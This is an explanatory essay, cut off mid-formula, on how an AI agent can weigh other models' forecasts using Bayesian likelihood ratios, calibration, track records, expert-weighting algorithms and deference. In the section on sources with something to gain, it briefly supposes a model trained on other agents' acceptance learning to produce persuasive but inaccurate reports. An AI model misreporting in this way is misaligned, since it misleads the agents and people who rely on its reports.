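# How an artificial agent should update its beliefs on the predictions of other machine-learning models

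## When one model's prediction is evidence for another

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information, forms a view of some situation and acts on it. Much of that information now comes from other machine-learning models. An agent may call a weather model for a forecast, read a message from a second agent, or open a web page that a chatbot wrote. These outputs are all predictions in a broad sense, because they assign a probability to a claim or simply assert it. The agent that sees a prediction is the receiver, and the model that produced it is the source. Long before language models existed, statisticians and philosophers studied how far a receiver should change its belief in response to a prediction. Their sources were human experts, but their mathematics does not require the source to be human.

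### Belief as a probability

A credence is a number that measures how confident an agent is in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credences to betting. In the simplest version, an agent with a credence of 0.8 in a claim will pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. The link is loose, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a good bet, but it gives one reason why credences should obey the rules of probability. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 and $30 for the two opposite bets, collect $100 whichever bet won, and lose $5.

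Suppose an agent has to forecast whether a river will flood next week, and floods occurred in 20% of comparable weeks on record. This 20% is the base rate, the frequency of this kind of event without regard to evidence about the particular case.

New evidence moves a credence by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose a gauge upstream reads high, and that such readings are six times as common before a flood as before a week without one. Six is then the likelihood ratio of the reading: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

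0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 lowers the belief. Many authors prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition.

With two gauges, the agent may multiply by both ratios only if the readings are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the river floods, one reading gives no further information about the other. Two good gauges can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because both track the river. They fail it when something other than the river makes their readings agree, such as a faulty transmitter they share.

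A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, if it gives a 20% chance of flooding in each of many weeks, about one in five of those weeks should bring a flood. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, though. If the river floods in 20% of weeks, a program that outputs 20% every week is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell which weeks are more likely to flood.

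The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, so lower is better. The program that always outputs 20% scores 0.16 over the long run. An equally well-calibrated rival that gives 60% in one week out of five and 10% in the rest scores 0.12, because it separates dangerous weeks from safe ones.

### A report as content and as evidence

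Suppose a source sends the message "50%, because the dam upstream is releasing water." The message's content is the fact about the dam, which the receiver can check and use in its own calculation. The message is also an event, in which a source with a particular track record output 50%, and that event can be evidence even if the receiver never learns about the dam.

Often an agent learns only that another model made a certain prediction. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* starts from the similar fact that people frequently learn an opinion without hearing the evidence behind it. Sometimes the source could not supply the evidence if asked. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses philosophers' standard example of chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones fairly reliably but cannot explain how. Two of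 them might look at the same chick and have credences of 0.7 and 0.9 that it is male, though neither can name the cues. Much like them, a neural network can turn satellite images into a flood probability without being able to explain what the estimate is based on.

The Bayesian treatment takes the statement "the source's credence is 50%" as one more proposition that the receiver has learned, and applies the usual rule to it. For the river, Easwaran and colleagues' formula becomes

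new odds of a flood = old odds × P(source reports 50% | flood) / P(source reports 50% | no flood),

where the bar means "given". Notice what has happened to the figure of 50%. It no longer enters the sum as a probability at all; it only labels which report arrived. From a source that normally gives 5%, a report of 50% may be alarming. From a source that gives 50% every week, it is worth nothing. And if a source nearly always gives 90% before a flood, its 50% could be a reason to relax.

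In the survey *Learning from Experts*, Valsecchi (2018) traces this way of thinking to papers that Morris published in 1974 and 1977. Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The expert's probability sums up what the expert knows, but the listener receives it as data and so needs a model of the expert. To get one, Morris proposed imagining that an honest clairvoyant has told you the event will happen, and asking what you would expect the expert to report. The expert's reports carry information if the clairvoyant's news would change your expectation a great deal, and you should ignore them if it would change nothing.

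Easwaran and colleagues warn against skipping this step and treating a report of 90% as though it came from a witness who is right nine times in ten. An observer can measure a witness's reliability over many assertions of "flood", but a credence of 0.9 is the source's own estimate in a single case. An overconfident source can be wrong about half the claims to which it gives that credence. "Reliability" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the share of warnings followed by floods or the share of floods preceded by warnings, and the two can differ greatly when floods are rare.

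This approach requires the receiver to have beliefs about the river and about every report that each source might make in either case. Easwaran and colleagues regard the rule as correct for an agent that has all those probabilities but unrealistically demanding for most agents, which is why many authors have looked for simpler formulas.

It also assumes that the source is honest, or at least has no stake in the outcome. The standard result in economics on sources that do have a stake, which Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982 and Valsecchi recounts, is that an expert whose interests conflict with the listener's will not reveal everything in equilibrium, so the listener gets at best a coarse version of what the expert knows. This matters a good deal when the source is an agent negotiating on someone else's behalf, but little when it is a flood model. A simpler problem is a source that always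 agrees with the listener. Valsecchi cites French's point that a listener might revise an opinion after hearing only that same opinion repeated back. Such a repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the listener no reason to revise.

### How predictions reach a receiver

The most visible way for an agent to get another model's prediction is a tool call, in which it runs the model as it would run a calculator. *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini language models, that answers questions about natural disasters. To work out which people an approaching storm threatens, the agent first calls a weather model for the areas at risk of hurricane-force winds, then combines that forecast with census figures and maps. It can also hand part of a question to "expert" sub-agents with models of their own. A sub-agent's reply may mix a model's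 raw output with the sub-agent's interpretation of it.

An ensemble merges several models' predictions about one case into a single prediction, and whoever receives it may never see how far the models disagreed. Efron and Barrington describe a similar method that combines models' features instead of their predictions. Google's researchers joined the numerical features that two models had learned, one from population data and one from landscapes, and used them to predict a US government index of risk from natural hazards. Across 20 hazards, the combined features did 11% better on average than either set alone.

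Retrieved text is harder to recognise as a prediction. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that both ChatGPT and Claude have given answers containing material from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an AI system generates for Elon Musk's company xAI. A receiver can recognise Grokipedia by its name, but many AI-generated pages have no such marker, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classifies as AI-generated about 16% of the sources that generative search engines cited. For ChatGPT alone, *RAG Collapse* (2026) puts the share at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Both papers' figures rest on guesses about who or what wrote a page, so the true share remains uncertain. Even at the lower figure, a receiver that assumes a person wrote every web page will often be wrong.

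A model can also receive a prediction as a training label, the target or score it learns from. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method for tuning chatbots such as ChatGPT. People rate a language model's answers, developers train a second model, the reward model, on those ratings, and they then use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model's weights. Each score is in effect a prediction of what a human rater would think. The language model cannot compare that prediction with other evidence before learning from it, because the score changes the weights the model would use to make the comparison.

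### Two forecasts of 50%

In the river example without the gauge, the agent knows only that the base rate for a flood next week is 20%. Two other models then each forecast a 50% chance of a flood, without giving reasons. Whether the agent should now believe 50%, 80% or something else depends on what data the two models used and how they err.

### Reading a belief off a language model

If the agent or its sources are language models, the first difficulty is deciding which number counts as a model's belief. A language model computes the probability that each possible token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to continue text may have no beliefs at all, because its internal states serve their function if they match the training data, whether or not the data are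 true. They think later training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because being true then becomes part of the states' function.

For models of that kind, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read off a credence, which they call revealed belief. When the model is asked "Is it the case that the river will flood?", its credence is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, divided by the total probability of all the ways of agreeing or disagreeing. If "yes" and its variants get 0.3, "no" and its variants get 0.3, and evasive replies get the rest, the credence is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. They concede that the method fails for a model that has learned to lie.

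The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is often the only option, because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take the stated number seriously. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers copied the model's internal activity at the line break just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed, which suggests that the model had already formed an estimate by the time it finished answering. That estimate also carried information that the answer's token probabilities did not.

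Still, a model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probability. On a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence, and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers. The models tested got fewer than three questions in ten right, and the gap may not be the same size for stronger models. The gap also varies with language. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured a calibration error (the average distance between confidence and accuracy) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two errors were about equal. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also finds stated confidence less reliable and more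 prone to overconfidence.

Token probabilities change with the text before the answer, which makes it hard to treat them as a model's real belief and its stated confidence as a poor copy. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of the same answer tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for an answer and a confidence. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, the right one had the higher token probability 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. It had the higher stated confidence 70% of the time. Which measure is better therefore depends partly on the prompt used to measure token probability.

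To update on a model's report by Bayes' rule, an agent needs only the report's likelihood ratio. It does not need to know what the model believes, or even whether the model has beliefs. But the ratio is specific to that kind of report. If an agent asks a language model whether the river will flood and the model writes "50%", the agent cannot work out how strong that evidence is from a record of the model's token probabilities on past floods.

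## Working out what a prediction is worth from the source's record

An agent that treats a prediction as data, as Morris proposed in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), still has to estimate the prediction's likelihood ratio. The best guide is usually a record of the source's earlier predictions and what happened after each.

Lund and Iyer (2024) work through Morris's approach in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, using an imaginary fact-finder, Alice, and a fingerprint examiner, Bert. Alice uses the same method whether Bert names a category, gives a number or reports the result of a computer algorithm, so an agent can use it on another model's output.

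### From a record to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a flood model only ever gives one of two forecasts, 50% or 10%, and a receiver has its record for 1,000 weeks:

| Forecast | Weeks with a flood | Weeks without | Share with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| 10% | 100 | 650 | 13% |
| All weeks | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The model gave 50% before 100 of the 200 floods, a rate of 0.5, and in 150 of the 800 weeks without a flood, a rate of 0.1875. The likelihood ratio of a "50%" forecast is therefore 0.5/0.1875, or 2.67. A receiver without the full table can get the same ratio from two percentages. Floods followed 40% of these forecasts, which is odds of 0.67, and the base rate of floods is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives about 2.67 again, because under Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

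If the receiver starts at 30% instead of 20% because its own soil sensors show wet ground, its odds are 0.43. Multiplying by 2.67 gives odds of 1.14, a probability of about 53%. If the receiver took the forecast at face value, as though half of such weeks ended in a flood, it would use a ratio of 1/0.25, or 4, and arrive at 63%.

The answer, 53%, is higher than both the receiver's 30% and the 40% in the record because each of those figures is above the base rate, so the wet ground and the forecast are two separate reasons to expect a flood. Dividing by the base-rate odds accounts for this. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, notes that published versions of the formula often leave this term out. Without it, the receiver would multiply 0.43 by 0.67 and fall to 22%, which is lower than the estimate from either sign alone. Morris's *Combining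 Expert Judgments* (1977) recommends multiplying a calibrated expert's probability by one's own and rescaling, but for a yes-or-no question that shortcut is safe only if the common starting point is even odds.

The 53% also depends on the soil readings and the flood model's forecast being conditionally independent. If the model already made full use of the same readings, the receiver has nothing to add and the answer is 40%. With partial overlap, the answer will usually lie in between. The main objection to Morris's multiplicative rule in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* is that it gives the receiver no way to express how far its own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. Morris wanted to spare people the work of specifying a complicated likelihood function, but the paper argues that calibrating the expert properly requires that work anyway. It is therefore worth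 some effort for an agent to find out what data a source uses, since in this example it could move the answer by 13 percentage points.

A source's record can also show that a report means something quite different from its wording. Lund and Iyer give the example of firearms examiners who compare two cartridge cases and call the result "inconclusive". In the study they cite, examiners said this in 11 of 1,090 comparisons where the same gun had fired both cases, and in 735 of 2,180 where different guns had. Examiners were about 33 times as likely to say it when the guns differed, so a verdict that sounds neutral was fairly strong evidence against a match. (Lund and Iyer leave aside complications such as laboratory policies that restrict when an examiner may rule out a match.) An agent that discards every "I can't tell" from another model may be discarding similar evidence.

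### Answers with several options

Many sources give an answer instead of a probability. Suppose a model picks one of four options, is right 80% of the time whichever option is correct, and answers A. The chance of that answer was 0.8 if A is correct, but if B is correct, it depends on how the model's mistakes are divided among the three wrong options.

- If its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, it answers A in 6.7% of the cases where B is correct. The evidence favours A over B by 0.8/0.067, or 12 to 1.
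- If it answers A every time it misses the right option, it does so in 20% of those cases, and the evidence favours A by only 4 to 1.

Accuracy is the same in both cases. Suppose the receiver initially gave B 50%, A 20%, and C and D 15% each. When the model answers A, the receiver multiplies each option's probability by the chance that the model would answer A if that option were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of A rises to 75% if the model's errors are spread evenly, but only to 50% if its wrong answers are always A.

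In the second case, the model's answers other than A become more informative, because its mistakes land on A and it rarely gives another answer wrongly. A benchmark would report 80% accuracy, but a receiver with no initial preference should assign A a probability of 57% when the model answers A, and B a probability of 92% when it answers B.

The receiver therefore needs a confusion matrix, which is a table with a row for each correct option and a column for each answer given. With four options it has 12 numbers to estimate, and with ten it has 90. The table works for a fixed list of options, such as types of land cover in a satellite image. In an exam, the letter A stands for something new in every question, so the receiver has to group wrong answers by a shared feature, such as being first in the list or being a popular misconception. Assuming that errors spread evenly is convenient, but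 it leads the receiver to trust the source too much when the source gives the answer it most often gives by mistake.

### How long a record has to be

Few receivers have 1,000 weeks of data. The Beta-Bernoulli model is a standard way to learn from fewer. It starts with imaginary cases that represent the receiver's initial guess, then adds real ones. A receiver that suspects the flood model has no skill might start with five imaginary "50%" forecasts, one of them before a flood. If it then sees ten real ones, four of them before floods, it estimates that floods follow (1 + 4)/(5 + 10), or 33%, of these forecasts, and the likelihood ratio is 2. After 100 real forecasts with 40 floods, the estimate is 41/105, or 39%, and the ratio is 2.56. Our receiver with the wet soil would move from 30% to 46% with the short record and to 52% with the long one.

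The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate, but they almost entirely determine the estimate for a new source. In Lund and Iyer's fingerprint example, Alice has not yet seen any record and assumes only that Bert has some ability, for instance that he declares a match more often when the prints do match. Averaging over every possibility compatible with that assumption, she gives his "identification" a likelihood ratio of 4. Bert then shows her a large study in which examiners declared an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of matching prints and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching ones. Her ratio rises to 358. The rates in the study give a ratio of about 418, which she would approach only with more data of the same kind.

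A stronger claim needs a longer record to support it. Alice's ratios for "inconclusive" and "exclusion" hardly change after a study of about 500 comparisons, while her ratio for "identification" is still rising after 5,000. This is because a very high ratio depends on an error being very rare, and it takes thousands of cases to tell a rate of one in 700 from one in 200. Lund and Iyer therefore object to calling a method "validated", which implies that it suddenly becomes trustworthy after a certain number of tests.

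Stating a bigger number doesn't help a source with no record. In Lund and Iyer's example, Bert announces a likelihood ratio of a billion, but Alice's own ratio for that announcement is only about 2, given the vague initial beliefs they chose for her. They criticise plugging an expert's ratio straight into one's own calculation, which they call "deferential Bayes". This fails when two experts state different ratios for the same fingerprint, because a listener can't adopt both.

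Counting each forecast separately becomes hopeless when a source gives 37% one week and 41% the next. Recalibration gets round this by fitting one curve to the whole record. In Kahn's version, which assumes that the source's log-odds follow a bell curve of the same width before floods and before dry weeks, the corrected log-odds are

κ × (stated log-odds − bias) + (1 − κ) × base-rate log-odds.

Bias is a constant lean towards one outcome. The calibration coefficient κ is 1 for a source whose forecasts the receiver can adopt unchanged, below 1 for an overconfident source and 0 for one with no information. If our flood model has no bias, a κ of 0.71 turns its 50% into the 40% found in the record, and its 10% into 12%, close to the 13% recorded. It would also turn a forecast of 90% into 76%, but the model has never given that forecast, so this figure is an extrapolation supported only by the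 assumed shape of the curve.

Valsecchi describes a simpler rule from Genest and Schervish for a receiver that cannot specify even this much and knows only what report it expects from the source on average. The new probability is the old one plus λ times the difference between the actual and the expected report. Our receiver, which starts at 30%, expects an average forecast of about 21%. With λ at 0.81, a report of 50% raises its probability to 53%, as before. The rule needs only one judgement, λ, while the full method needs a whole likelihood function. *Calibrating and Aggregating Expert Judgement* reports that practitioners have used Bayesian methods less than simple pooling partly because that function is difficult to specify and the results are too sensitive to the inputs. Early Bayesian models also treated all experts as interchangeable and ignored calibration, which often made their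 conclusions far too confident.

Even a long record can mislead an agent if most of its questions are unlike the one the agent is asking. Suppose a model has answered 900 easy yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50%. Its overall accuracy is 86%, which suggests a likelihood ratio of about 6, but its answer to a hard question is no evidence at all because it is right only half the time. Agents tend to ask for help with questions they find hard, so the average may mostly reflect questions on which they don't need help. Lund and Iyer recommend publishing every test result with its circumstances, instead of a single error rate, so that each recipient can judge which tests resemble its own case.

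If only the base rate changes, the receiver may keep part of what it has learned. Suppose the flood model is used on a river that floods in 5% of weeks. If the model responds to the same signs in the same way, a "50%" forecast still has a ratio of 2.67, but the probability of a flood after it falls from 40% to 12%. A receiver that had memorised "50% means 40%" would greatly overestimate the risk. The ratio becomes unreliable if the developers have adjusted the model for the new river.

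### Weighting sources by their past losses

An agent can learn from sources without modelling them. Prediction with expert advice, a field of machine learning, studies a forecaster that hears from *K* sources in each of *T* rounds, makes its own forecast, and then learns the outcome. Each forecast incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared error of a probability. The usual method, known as Hedge or the exponentially weighted average forecaster, starts with equal weights and forecasts the weighted average. After each round it multiplies every source's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales, where η is a learning rate. Suppose one source gives a 50% chance of a flood, another gives 10%, and the river floods. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.81, and with η at 0.136 the first source's weight grows by 8% relative to the other's.

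The measure of success is regret, the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of whichever single source turns out to have done best. *MetaCURL* (2024) states the bound for convex losses, a class that includes squared error:

regret ≤ (ln *K*)/η + η*T*/8.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, without rescaling them. If each weight starts at 1/*K*, the sum is always at least the weight of the best source, which is e^(−η × its total loss)/*K*. Each round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η × the forecaster's loss + η²/8). Comparing these two limits after *T* rounds and taking logarithms gives the bound. With the best choice of η, the bound is √((*T*/2) ln *K*), the form that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire. For 10 sources and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34 units of loss, or 0.034 per round. The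 textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simpler argument to prove a looser bound, which is about 68 units for the same example.

Unlike a Bayesian calculation, the regret bound assumes nothing about the process that generates the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* calls this approach prediction of individual sequences. The bound of 34 holds for any sequence of floods, even if the sources get worse or someone picks the outcomes to make the forecaster do badly. But it covers only the total regret over the whole run, not any particular week. A Bayesian calculation gives the receiver a probability for next week's flood, though that probability is only as good as the prior and likelihoods used.

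Low regret also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. A source that gives 50% every week has a squared error of 0.25 each time, or 250 over 1,000 weeks. If the best of the ten sources does no better than that, the bound allows the receiver a total squared error of up to 284. Hedge's forecast is also a weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of the sources' forecasts. When two sources both forecast 50%, Hedge forecasts 50% whatever their weights. If each had the record in our table and their reports were conditionally independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the base-rate odds by 2.67 twice, which gives a probability of 64%.

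The two approaches are the same when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a source gave to what happened, and η is 1. Then e^(−loss) is that probability, and multiplying the weights by it is Bayes' rule, applied to the question of which source's probabilities describe the river correctly. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) accordingly calls the starting weights a prior and the updated ones a posterior. Regret under this loss is never more than ln *K*, about 2.3 for ten sources, however long the run. So a Bayesian who wrongly assumes that one of the sources is correct still has a total loss close to that of the best source.

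Silent updates cause trouble for both approaches. Companies can replace the model behind a service without changing its name, which leaves the receiver with a record of a model that no longer exists. Suppose source A loses 0.1 less per week than source B for 500 weeks. Then A's developer replaces the model, and A loses 0.1 more per week than B. At that point A has nearly 900 times B's weight, and it keeps the larger weight until week 1,000, when their total losses are equal. Regret stays low throughout, since neither source was better over the whole run, but a receiver that had switched to B when the model was replaced would have lost about 50 units less.

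The usual remedy is to give older cases less weight. If the receiver multiplies its old counts or losses by 0.98 every week, its record is effectively about 50 weeks long. A record limited in this way can never support a strong claim, for the same reason that Alice's ratio needed thousands of cases. If the provider publishes version numbers, it is better to start a new record at each version and add a few imaginary cases to represent the old one.

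*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts, in which plain averages, which ignore every source's record, proved very hard to beat. The explanations it gives include uncertainty in the estimated weights and instability in the models. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. A source's record is worth using when it is long and the source is stable, because otherwise the weights learned from it may be mostly noise.

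### Whether a free forecast can do harm

Keeping a record takes work, so an agent might reasonably ask whether to look at the forecast at all. I. J. Good answered a general form of this question in 1967, when he proved that a Bayesian never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before choosing an act. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

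The argument is short. For each report that might arrive, the receiver can pick the act that is best given that report. One option is always to pick the act it would have chosen without looking, so choosing report by report can't do worse on average than a single choice for all of them. In symbols, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is the utility of act *j* under report *k*, weighted by that report's probability, then

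Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the report. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the analogy of taxes. A government that may choose the best tax regime for each state separately can't do worse than it would with one regime for the whole country.

Suppose the receiver that gives a flood a 30% chance would suffer $100,000 of damage from one unless it puts up barriers for $40,000. Without a forecast, it leaves the barriers in storage and expects to lose $30,000. With the forecast, it expects to hear "50%" with probability 0.28, which would raise its belief to 53% and lead it to put up the barriers. Otherwise it hears "10%", its belief falls to 21%, and it leaves them in storage. Its expected loss with the forecast is $26,250, so the forecast is worth $3,750, which is the most the receiver should lose to fees or delay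 in getting it. Morris had already asked in a 1974 paper what an expert is worth in money.

The theorem holds even when the source is not a good one. In Ahmed and Salow's example of a racing tipster, the listener doesn't have to think the tip reliable, but must have some opinion about how reliable it is and act on that opinion. This premise fails when a receiver takes forecasts at face value. If the price of the barriers rises to $60,000, a receiver that uses the record reaches 53%, leaves the barriers down and is no worse off for having seen the forecast. A receiver that takes "50%" at face value reaches 63% and puts them up. Judged by the correct probabilities, its expected loss is $31,875, more than the $30,000 it would have faced with no forecast. The forecast was free, so the extra loss comes entirely from how the receiver updated.

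Even a perfect Bayesian can only expect to gain from a prediction, based on its beliefs before seeing it. A particular prediction can mislead the agent, and if its beliefs about the source are wrong, it may lose on average too.

Good also assumed that the agent knows exactly which observation it has made. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, which an observer can judge only to within one place. If the hand is at 52, the observer can only narrow it down to 51, 52 or 53, two of which are odd. Wherever the hand points, looking makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem more likely. Someone offered bets on odd and even, at 60 cents to win a dollar, would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether this describes evidence correctly. Ordinary uncertainty about what one has learned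 is less of a problem for Good's result, which Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended to agents that receive uncertain evidence and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule for such evidence.

Information can also hurt an agent when its opponent knows the agent has it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, recounts a game by Martin Osborne in which both players earn 2 if neither knows the true state of the world. If one player learns the state and the other knows this, the informed player earns at most 1.5, because her opponent changes his play in anticipation of how she will use her knowledge. An agent bargaining with another could be hurt in the same way if the other knows it has a forecasting tool. Wheeler also discusses agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem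 does not hold in general under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

Savage's version of the argument assumes that a person "is free to ignore the observation". A language model may not have this freedom. Once another model's answer is in its input, the answer can affect its output even if the record shows that the source is worthless. When this happens, leaving the answer out is better than asking the model to disregard it.

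### Sources with something to gain

A record shows how a source behaved under the incentives it had at the time. Valsecchi reviews several economic models in which those incentives matter. In one by Sobel, the decision-maker doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy, and the two meet repeatedly. The decision-maker can check each piece of advice afterwards, so the adviser has reason to build a reputation for truthfulness. This incentive is reassuring as long as the future matters to the adviser, but it also makes a hundred honest reports on small matters weak evidence about a report on a large one, where the adviser could gain more from a single lie than it would lose by ruining its reputation.

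A source that only wants to look competent can distort its reports even if it has no interest in the receiver's decision. In a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, experts who care about their reputation for forecasting skill gain by misreporting if the listener assumes they are truthful. In the most informative equilibrium, an expert can send only two distinct messages, so the listener learns which way the evidence points but not how strongly. In another of their models, a contest in which the closest forecast wins, experts exaggerate how they differ from other forecasters, because a win is worth more when fewer others share it. Scharfstein and Stein describe the opposite temptation, which is to copy an earlier forecaster so that any mistake is shared.

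Weighting sources by their records can give them a reason to misreport. Bayarri and DeGroot studied experts who want as much weight as possible and know that a decision-maker will reweight them according to how well they predicted. An expert who starts with almost no weight does best to put probability 1 on a single outcome, while one who starts with nearly all the weight never reports an extreme prediction. The only smooth measure of what an expert might want that they found always makes honest reporting the best choice is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's weight and everyone else's.

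Most forecasting models have no such aims, but a developer might train a model on how often other agents accept its answers, and the model could then learn to produce reports that win acceptance without being accurate. The receiver should estimate such a source's likelihood ratios only from cases with the same stakes and incentives as the current one. Consulting a second source with opposite interests can also help. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a decision-maker always benefits from hearing two experts with opposing biases, although it never learns everything they know.

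### Scoring a source by its agreement with the receiver

All of these methods need outcomes, which are often late or missing. Agreement with the receiver is a poor substitute for them. Suppose the receiver is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A source that is always right agrees with it on only 70% of them, while a copy of the receiver agrees on all of them. Scoring by agreement would therefore rank the copy higher, even though it adds nothing to what the receiver already believes.

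How often a source agrees with the receiver can still help show how accurate the source is. If the receiver does better than chance and the source's errors are independent of its own, more accurate sources agree with it more often. A source that is right 90% of the time would agree with this receiver on 66% of questions, so a receiver that knows its own accuracy can work out the 90% from the 66%. The calculation fails when the two make the same mistakes, as they would if one were a copy of the other. Statisticians can also estimate reliability from the agreement among several sources without any known outcomes, but their methods too need assumptions about how the errors are related.

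A Bayesian receiver should trust a source less after a single surprising report. Suppose the receiver thinks it equally likely that a source is right 90% of the time or is merely guessing. It gives a claim a 5% probability, and the source asserts the claim. The receiver's belief in the claim should rise to 11%, while its belief that the source is a good one should fall from 50% to 22%. Both changes are correct if the 5% was well founded. If it was not, the receiver has lowered its trust in a good source for being right, and it will give less weight to that source's next correction. More reports from the same source won't necessarily fix this, since the receiver judges each of them by the same mistaken beliefs. It needs some cases in which it learns what happened, even if it has to spend resources to find out.

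## Deferring to another model, and disagreeing with an equal

The simplest way to use a trusted source is to take over its probability as one's own. This is deference, and it has an exact definition. A receiver defers to a source about a claim if, for every number *p*,

P(claim | the source's probability for the claim is *p*) = *p*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* connects this idea of an "expert" probability with Gaifman (1988) and Hall (2004). The entry's main example is objective chance. Someone who knows that an atom has a 30% chance of decaying within the hour, and knows nothing else relevant, should be 30% confident that it will.

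A receiver shouldn't defer to our flood model from the last section as it stands, because floods followed only 40% of its "50%" forecasts. The receiver could defer to a corrected version that outputs 40% and 13% instead, but only if the receiver knew nothing else about the river.

### Evidence the source doesn't have

The receiver whose sensors detected wet soil has evidence besides the corrected forecast. If it defers to that forecast, it ends up with a probability of 40%, and its sensor readings have no effect.

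Hall's distinction between two kinds of expert helps here. A database expert deserves deference because it has more information than you. An analyst expert deserves it because it is better at judging how one fact bears on another. With an analyst, you should adopt the probability it would have if it also had your evidence *E*:

P(claim | *E*, and the source's probability for the claim given *E* is *x*) = *x*.

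So the receiver should ask the flood model for the probability of a flood given that the soil sensors read wet. If the model had no information about the soil, a good answer would be the 53% from the last section. If it had already used satellite estimates of soil moisture, the answer might be 42%. Asking for this conditional probability also accounts for the overlap between the sensor and satellite evidence, which the receiver couldn't do itself without knowing the model's inputs.

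An agent can often give another model new evidence by rerunning it with an extra input or, for a language model, by adding the evidence to the prompt. If a forecasting model has a fixed list of inputs, the agent has to combine the evidence with the model's prediction itself. Giving the model the evidence is also a bad idea if the model has plenty of data but is poor at judging what new evidence means.

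### Trusting a source without matching it

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines another reason the definition is too strict. It calls an expert modest if the expert is not certain that its own probabilities are the expert ones. A receiver that learns the expert's probabilities becomes certain that they are the expert ones, but a modest expert is not certain of this, so the two assign different probabilities to that claim. A receiver that thinks the expert might be modest therefore cannot satisfy the definition for every claim.

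The usual repair is to adopt the probabilities the source would have if it learned what its own probabilities were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose that either *a* or *b* is true and the receiver gives each 50%. The source always gives 20% to the true one and 80% to the false one, and the receiver knows this. But a source that learned its own probabilities could infer the truth from them, so under the repaired rule, the receiver still counts as deferring to it.

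Dorst and colleagues propose instead that to defer is to prefer, for any decision whatever, that the source's probabilities make the choice. Suppose the source gives *a* 90% when *a* is true, and gives *b* 80% when *b* is true. The receiver should let this source decide, although on hearing "90%" it should become certain of *a* and not merely 90% confident. They prove that the preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

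E(*X* | the source's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

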